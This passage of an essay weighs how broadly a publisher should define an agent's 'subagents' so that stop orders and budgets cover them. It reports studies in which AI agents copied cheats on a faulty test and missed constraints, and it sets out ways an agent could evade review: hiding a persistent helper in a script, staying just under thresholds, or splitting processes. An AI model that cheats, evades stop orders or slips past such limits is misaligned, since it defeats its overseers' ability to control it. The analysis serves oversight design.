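In these experiments, the agents worked as equals and none created another. But each agent had the rule in its instructions, and most parent agents could do no more than that to pass a rule on. Suppose one of the directory agent's helpers can't open a bakery's website and enters "9 to 5" as a guess. The database accepts the entry because the field is no longer empty. Other helpers who read the record may then start guessing too, even though each has an instruction never to guess.

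A parent can reduce this risk by controlling what its helpers read. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. It therefore seems safer to start a helper with a short brief than with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, provided the brief includes the constraints.

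Warnings also helped, especially early ones. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning about the faulty test, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating didn't always spread among other models either. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, versus 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

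### Messages that arrive too late

A constraint can also fail because the agent doesn't read it in time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people wanted different things from a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four kinds of scenario. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%.

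This setting is the least like a parent agent with its helpers, because the agents served different people and had no shared goal. The results mostly concern how much the agents got done, which depends heavily on coordination. A parent agent that knows all the requests is closer to the single agent, which did better.

In some scenarios the agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered or booked in only 47–67% of those runs. The agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context and 19–36% when it wasn't. Similarly, the directory agent could send "stop" to a second instance already halfway through changing 400 listings, but the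 message might not be in that instance's context when it makes the next change.

A technical check worked better than asking agents to be careful. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a guard that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the guard. House rules against overriding others and ordering early improved the Claude teams' results but left them well below the single agent's. The publisher could similarly have the database refuse an edit unless the helper has just checked for a stop order.

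### Instructions to and from Claude's subagents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes operators, the businesses and individuals who build products with Claude, from users, who talk to Claude through those products. When Claude starts subagents that are also Claude, it acts as their operator or user. Whatever they send back counts as information, like a search result, and the parent doesn't have to follow any instructions in it.

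A Claude subagent should treat its parent roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, following reasonable instructions without being given reasons but refusing anything seriously unethical. A script, by contrast, will delete every file in a folder if its code contains that command. If the training works, some constraints survive even when the parent forgets to pass them on or deliberately leaves them out.

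Under the constitution, Claude can also follow a request for more caution without proof that it came from the operator, but it should be warier of a request that would unlock unusual behaviour. By the same reasoning, a subagent could obey "make no more changes" from a doubtful source, though anyone able to send it messages could then interrupt its work.

These roles don't specify which limits the parent has to pass on. A Claude subagent with excellent values can still overspend if it hasn't been told about the $200 budget. OpenAI's Model Spec is more direct and requires a model to keep its sub-agents within the scope agreed for its own task.

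Treating a subagent's output as information protects the parent only from following orders in it. The shared record in Vaid's experiments didn't order any agent to cheat, but the agents copied what they saw in it. The constitution says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. It also says that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it, so a parent can't assume that every model it calls has the same values.

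### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic has since run a far larger team of agents with very little human direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days in the programming language Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model produced the proof again, using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls.

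The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that one agent led 999 others in reconstructing a proof of Fermat's theorem in 28.7 hours. Within ten minutes, the lead had set up five database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and notes, and recording results. Each helper had its own virtual machine and code branch, and sent finished work to a shared main branch.

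As the work went on, the helpers began to create subtasks and take them on without waiting for the lead. Near the end, about 750 of them worked on the hardest part and divided it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep.

A helper in this system can delegate work by adding a row to a table, and another helper that is already running can pick it up. No new process has to start, so the ten levels wouldn't count toward a limit on subagent nesting depth, such as Claude Code's default of three layers. Nayebi's spawn action wouldn't cover this kind of delegation either. If a constraint has to follow the work, the row needs to include it.

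The project is good evidence that a parent can get a very large team to meet a precise goal. But a result counted only once Lean had accepted it, so the proof didn't depend on every helper being careful or honest. For the September proof, Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the theorem the agents proved matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. Vaid's agents had the opposite incentive, because their faulty test rewarded cheating. The directory is somewhere in between, because a program can check that the opening hours are in the right format, but somebody may have to phone the bakery to find out whether they are true.

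### A single call, a working instance and a new model

Calling a model for a single translation differs little in practice from running a script, because the model has no budget to exceed and nothing to stop once it has replied. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but currently do worse when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. The directory agent can treat the translation as a tool's output, provided it checks the text and ignores any instructions in it. A bad reply can still influence what the directory agent does next, but the constraint on that influence belongs with the directory agent.

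The publisher should treat a second instance with tools and an hour's task as a subagent, even if its weights are identical to its parent's. It can find another agent's bad example in a shared file, leave a problem to somebody else or miss a message while it works. Its own brief needs to include the budget and the stop rule, and a technical check should make it look for a stop order before it acts. If there are several instances, one of them or the parent should be responsible for the combined result.

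Thornley's argument about altered agents is most relevant to a newly trained model, because a publisher can watch for training runs more easily than it can judge every prompt. The photo sorter can't read instructions, so any limit on it must come from its training data or the program that runs it. If it only labels photographs when the directory agent calls it, it can remain a tool.

A new model that could run the whole directory would be a subagent and possibly a successor, and the publisher would know less about it than about a copy of the parent. None of the three studies involved training a new model, so they don't show whether an agent would pass its constraints on to one. Giving the new model the parent's prompt wouldn't be enough, because it might not have learned to follow such instructions. The publisher should test whether the new model stops when told, both alone and alongside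 other agents, before giving it access to the directory.

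## How broad the definition should be

The publisher still has to decide which processes its stop order and budget should cover, and the criteria lead to different answers. The table compares their results on the eight test cases. The first three criteria classify a process as a tool or a subagent, while inherited permissions only limit what it can do.

| Test case | Goal-directed behaviour | Influence, judged by the worst day | Control | Inherited permissions |
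|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-off renaming script | Tool | Tool | Tool | Covered |
| 2. Nightly job | Tool | Subagent | Subagent | Covered, if its credential expires |
| 3. Program that adjusts itself by feedback | Borderline | Subagent | Subagent, unless it stops with the agent | Covered only with a cap at the advertising company |
| 4. One translation call | Disputed | Tool | Tool | Not covered, but it can only return text |
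| 5. Second model instance with tools | Subagent | Subagent | Subagent | Access covered, behaviour not |
| 6. Newly trained photo sorter | Disputed | Subagent | Tool, while only the agent can run it | Covered on the publisher's computers |
| 7. Person paid for a photograph | Subagent | Tool | Tool for the errand as ordered | Not covered, apart from the fee |
| 8. Person hired to run a project | Subagent | Subagent | Subagent, within the limits of what an employer may ask | Covered only for their logins |

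The three criteria agree only that the script is a tool and that the second model instance and the project manager are subagents. Most of the disagreement comes from the test for goal-directed behaviour. Influence and control give different answers only for the photo sorter, which could put the wrong picture on all 400 listings but does nothing unless the directory agent runs it. They agree on some of the other cases only because of where the publisher happens to set its threshold for influence.

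A narrow rule could cover only the people an agent hires and model instances with tools. A middle rule could cover everything that at least one criterion might treat as a subagent, which leaves out only the script. A broad rule would cover the script too.

### Loopholes just outside the definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that an agent may exploit gaps in a narrower one. Armstrong argued in 2016 that an imperfect definition gives an AI an incentive to create a subagent that falls just outside it.

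Narrow definitions based on the type of process have an obvious gap. Suppose the publisher's rule covers model instances with tools but exempts scripts and single model calls. The directory agent can write a script that sends a model some text, carries out the command in the reply, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The rule exempts the script and each call, but together they make up a model instance with tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop, and the loop can be a few lines of code.

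The middle rule closes this gap because it covers the model calls. Even the broad rule leaves some cases unresolved, because somebody has to decide whether the agent started a process. If the agent posts its method on a forum and a volunteer sets up the nightly job, it is unclear whether the job counts as the agent's.

Soares and colleagues object to relying on any list of forbidden acts, however long. Their example is an agent that would benefit from misleading its programmers about its goal. If the programmers add a penalty for deception, the agent would still benefit from their false belief, so it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider the search itself a mistake, even if everyone expects it to fail, because the programmers are running code that will harm them if the search succeeds. They compare the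 penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. A sensible engineer would redesign the toaster rather than make the two elements compete.

This objection applies to a broad definition as well as a narrow one. An agent that would gain from a helper nobody can stop will keep looking for one, and a broader definition only makes the search harder. A better solution is an agent that gains nothing from such a helper, but nobody has fully achieved this for created agents. Even Hudson's method relies on a penalty and a set of forbidden actions.

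The objection also matters less for an agent that isn't searching for anything. The directory agent left the nightly job running because nobody had told it to include the job, and adding one line to the list would have fixed that. Even after the underlying design has been improved, a simple safeguard is probably still worth adding.

### How much checking is enough?

Soares and colleagues worried about endless rechecking because each further check can still reduce the expected loss. Suppose the nightly job has a 1% chance of ignoring a stop order, which would cost the publisher $1,000. The expected loss is $10. If each check finds nine out of ten remaining faults, the expected loss falls to $1 after one check, 10 cents after two and 1 cent after three.

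If each check costs 50 cents, the second is worth doing because it saves 90 cents, but the third is not because it saves only 9 cents. An agent that weighs costs against savings therefore stops after two checks, while one that must be certain whatever the cost never stops, because the chance of a fault never reaches zero.

Even one check on the renaming script is a waste, because nobody would ever need to stop it. If a broad rule required the same check for every process, most of the checking effort would go to scripts like this one.

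### What a ban on subagents would give up

The strongest argument against a broad definition is that delegation is useful, though how useful depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. In one example, the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

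The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic found that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On the web-search test BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on a problem. This leaves open whether one agent given the same number of tokens would do as well.

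*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this by giving single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens. The questions required combining several facts, and the teams used five designs, including debates and chains of workers. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for debating agents and 37.6% for a chain of workers. With 100 tokens, the chain beat the single agent by 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models hardly reason on such a small budget.

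They also give a theoretical reason. Let *C* be everything a single agent has in its context, *M* the messages that a team's members pass on, and *Y* the right answer. Since the agents write the messages from what is in the context, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This favours the single agent only if it makes full use of its context, and long contexts make that difficult.

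Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain when this difficulty outweighs the information that handoffs lose. In their illustrative example, an agent works through a ledger, and each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. This raises the chance of failure at every later step by about 0.2 percentage points. Giving each step to a fresh agent avoids the build-up, but each handoff adds about 2.15 points of risk, mostly because the summary leaves something out. Over *L* steps, the extra risks add up to roughly

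single agent: 0.2 × *L*(*L* − 1)/2
team: 2.15 × (*L* − 1).

The two are equal when 0.1 × *L* = 2.15, so the team does better from 22 steps onward. A five-step task should stay with one agent.

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with a small open model, giving each agent in the team five transactions. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context held under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. They predicted from such measurements that the team would start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions. It did so at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100). At 100 transactions, the two systems wrote about the same number of tokens, but the single agent read ten times as many. Delegation therefore used fewer tokens here, though the evidence comes from only one model and one task.

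Good results also depend on who divides up the work. Anchan and Sen describe an audit in which GPT-5 had to follow investors' transactions through long price tables. A division of labour designed by experts raised its score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more. Automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. Another study they cite found that adding agents reduced performance by up to 70% on tasks that required step-by-step planning.

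One of their results suggests that banning subagents could even make an agent less safe. They gave the small model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the top of the context to end with an answer in a set form. With no extra text, the model always included the required answer line. With about 63,000 tokens in the context, its arithmetic was about as good, but it left out the line in 51 replies (25.5%), 47 of which still had the right number.

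The publisher's budget and stop rule are also instructions at the top of a context. If the directory agent isn't allowed to delegate, a week of work will separate those instructions from its next action, whereas a new helper with a short brief would have them only a little way back in its context. However, a rule about the form of an answer matters much less than a stop rule, and larger models may retain both better.

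### Thousands of pages and a thousand agents

The largest recent projects suggest that a ban would prevent a lot of useful work. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments that needed resolving, along with many minor errors.

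A ban on agents creating other agents might not have prevented this, since people directed the swarms and could have started every agent themselves. Approving 50 agents at two minutes each takes less than two hours. Requiring approval for every program the agents wrote would have stopped the project, because they produced about 1.8 million lines of code a day.

In some newer projects, agents decide more for themselves. The company has since converted the Stacks Project, a reference work in algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Mehta says in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found their own tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and built a working prototype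 of an operating system, including drivers, windows and an installer.

In June 2025, Anthropic still considered most coding tasks a poor fit for teams of agents, partly because agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. An estimate of how much useful work a ban prevents can therefore go out of date within a year or two. Even now, using more agents doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic reports that several early attempts at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

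A rule that covers single model calls would also affect much smaller savings. Anthropic recommends one arrangement in which the cheaper Sonnet 5 does the work and calls Fable 5 for advice about once per task. The Decoder reports that this gave about 92% of Fable 5's performance on a coding test at 63% of the cost. Requiring a person to approve each call for advice could eliminate much of that saving.

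### A day with 1,000 launches

How much work a broad rule creates also depends on what people have to do about each process. Suppose a larger publisher runs several agents, which together start 1,000 processes in a day: 940 scripts, 40 scheduled jobs, 15 model calls, 4 model instances with tools and 1 hired person. An editor spends two minutes reviewing each process that the rule covers.

| Rule | Reviews | Time | What escapes review |
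|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: everything | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | Nothing, if the reviewers stay attentive |
| Middle: everything except scripts | 60 | 2 hours | 940 scripts |
| Narrow: model instances and people | 5 | 10 minutes | 940 scripts, 40 jobs and 15 model calls |

The broad rule would keep more than four people busy for eight hours. If the publisher has only one editor, each process gets about 29 seconds. Suppose an editor notices 80% of badly instructed model instances when spending two minutes on each, but only 20% when spending 29 seconds. The broad rule then gives less protection against the riskiest processes than the narrow one, even though it covers everything the narrow one does.

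In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, the programmer Garg (2026) describes finding that Claude Code's subagents don't automatically load the skills, or sets of instructions, that are active in the main session. Garg first considered approving every subagent before it started, but dropped the idea, similarly expecting to end up approving requests on autopilot. Approvals would also have missed the cause, which was that the main agent hadn't been told it had to pass the skills on. Garg now has it state which skills each subagent needs. This is one person's experience, but the same reasoning applies to constraints. If parent agents leave out the budget because they assume helpers inherit it, telling them otherwise takes less work than reviewing every helper they start.

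The narrow rule takes only ten minutes, but it leaves out scheduled jobs, which accumulate, whereas scripts disappear when they finish. If the agents set up 40 jobs every day and nobody removes any, 1,200 are running after 30 days. Under the narrow rule, no editor has looked at any of them, so when somebody presses the stop button, perhaps nobody will know what is still running.

The middle rule includes the jobs and takes two hours. Its weakness is that if the editor reviews only what an agent labels as a job or a model call, the agent can write a script that schedules a job, and neither is reviewed. The publisher can prevent this by holding each request at the scheduler and at the connection to the model provider, whatever sent it. A script can still do damage directly, for example by deleting photographs, but inherited permissions can limit that without a review.

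### When is a review worth two minutes?

The right breadth depends on what could go wrong. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. It is worth doing if

chance of a fault × damage × share of faults that a review catches > $1.

Suppose a review costs $1 and catches half of all faults. A directory script with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 of damage has an expected cost of 10 cents, so reviewing it saves 5 cents and isn't worth the price. A scheduled job with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $1,000 of damage has an expected cost of $10, so reviewing it saves $5 and is worth the price.

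In a hospital, a script that adjusts drug doses might have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, but the fault would do $1 million of damage. Each review would save $500 on average, so the hospital should review every such script, even if there are 940 a day. Keeping agents away from the dosing system would probably be better. A broad definition therefore makes sense for a few dangerous settings, even if a narrower one is enough elsewhere.

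The effect of capability is less clear. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes in its scripts, which is a reason to review fewer of them. It can also do more with delegation, so a broad rule prevents more useful work. Both effects favour a narrower rule as agents improve, as long as their faults are accidental.

The formula does not hold for an agent that is trying to avoid the stop order, because the chance of a fault in each kind of process then depends on which kinds people review. Suppose it could hide a lasting helper in a model instance, a scheduled job or a script. If the editor reviews instances and jobs and catches 80% of the bad ones, the agent will use a script and the editor will catch nothing. Reviewing only some kinds of process can therefore be useless against this agent, even if it works well against accidents.

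Reviewing the scripts too may not help much, because a very capable agent can probably write one that looks harmless in a two-minute review. To constrain such an agent, the publisher needs broad limits that work even if nobody notices a problem, such as a database that accepts only 50 changes a day. These limits add almost no work per process, so a broad definition is burdensome mainly when a person has to check each process.

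### Rules with several grades

A rule can therefore be broad for duties that are easy to meet and narrow for burdensome ones. Some rules in use are already graded. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the company added guidelines to the lead agent's prompt. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents.

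Garg lets the main agent start two to four subagents at once. To start five or more, it must first consider merging tasks that share files or conventions, and ask for confirmation. It must also ask when it is unclear which subagent owns a file. Garg doesn't regard these numbers as universal and tested them only with Sonnet 5.

Both rules are meant mainly to prevent waste and confusion, and they depend mostly on the number of helpers. A safety rule should also depend on what each process can do. Four features seem most relevant, and each requires a different duty.

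| Feature | What the publisher asks | What the process needs as the answer rises |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | How long can it run without renewal? | An expiry date and regular checks for a stop order |
| Discretion | How much does it decide for itself? | A brief that includes the constraints, and somebody responsible for the result |
| Reach | How much can it spend or change? | A firm cap, and approval above a certain amount |
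| Difficulty of stopping | What would it take to stop it? | A tested way to stop it before it starts, or a way to send a cancellation |

These duties fit the test cases better than a single label does. The nightly job is persistent but has no discretion, so it needs an expiry date and a stop check but no instructions about honesty. The feedback program needs a spending cap, whether or not it has a goal. The photographer can spend nothing beyond the fee, but the agent can't shut down a person as it could a program, so it needs a phone number to reach them. The renaming script needs only its inherited permissions.

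This rule makes the publisher's 1,000 launches manageable. Every process automatically gets a log entry and inherits the agent's permissions, and each of the 40 jobs gets an expiry date, so none can run unnoticed for years. The editor reviews the four model instances, the hired person and any jobs with unusual reach. If there are five such jobs, the reviews take 20 minutes, only ten more than under the narrow rule.

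### Do more grades mean more loopholes?

One objection to grading is that an agent can stay just below every threshold, even if four features with three levels each create eight of them. If the limits are 24 hours, $50 and 100 listings, the agent can create a job that runs for 23 hours, spends $49 and changes 99 listings.

The exact position of a threshold matters more when an agent gains more by staying just outside it. If the definition has a single dividing line, a process that falls just outside it escapes every duty. If each duty has its own threshold, a job that stays below the one for persistence may escape the expiry date but still has a spending cap. The features shouldn't be combined into one score, because an agent could then offset a high level of one with low levels of the others.

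Some duties can also increase gradually, so there is no threshold to exploit. If the publisher requires one minute of review for every $10 a process can spend, reducing a job's limit from $50 to $49 saves only six seconds of review.

Even when duties increase gradually, an agent might reduce them by splitting one process into several. Under the same rule, a process that can spend $100 needs ten minutes of review, and ten processes that can spend $10 each need ten minutes in total, so the agent gains nothing by splitting. If review time instead rose with the square of the spending, the single process might need 100 minutes and the ten small ones still only ten in total, which would give the agent a strong reason to split. A steep scale may still be right if large processes are disproportionately dangerous, but the publisher would then have to base the duties on the combined total of everything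 an agent starts.

Discretion is the hardest feature to grade because it has no unit. The publisher can read a job's schedule and spending limit from its settings, but would have to judge how much a model decides for itself. The publisher shouldn't leave that judgment to the agent, which may understate its helpers' discretion to get lighter duties. A safer, though cruder, rule is to give the highest grade for discretion to any process that can call a model repeatedly and act on the replies, however simple its task.

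The same default could apply to anything the publisher can't classify. An unfamiliar process would start with the strictest duties, which would be relaxed only after somebody showed that it is short-lived, limited and easy to stop. A gap in the definition would then slow the agent down instead of giving it more freedom. This doesn't answer Soares and colleagues' objection, because an agent that wants a helper nobody can stop will now look for one that seems harmless. But such a helper is harder to find, since it has to seem harmless on every feature.

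Grades also make a rule longer, which is a drawback in an agent's prompt. Garg keeps standing instructions short because every session has to load them again, and before adding a line asks whether a competent agent would decide correctly if it knew one missing fact. Most of the grades don't need to be in the prompt, because the scheduler can add an expiry date to every job and the payment system can enforce the caps, whether or not the agent remembers the reasons for them.
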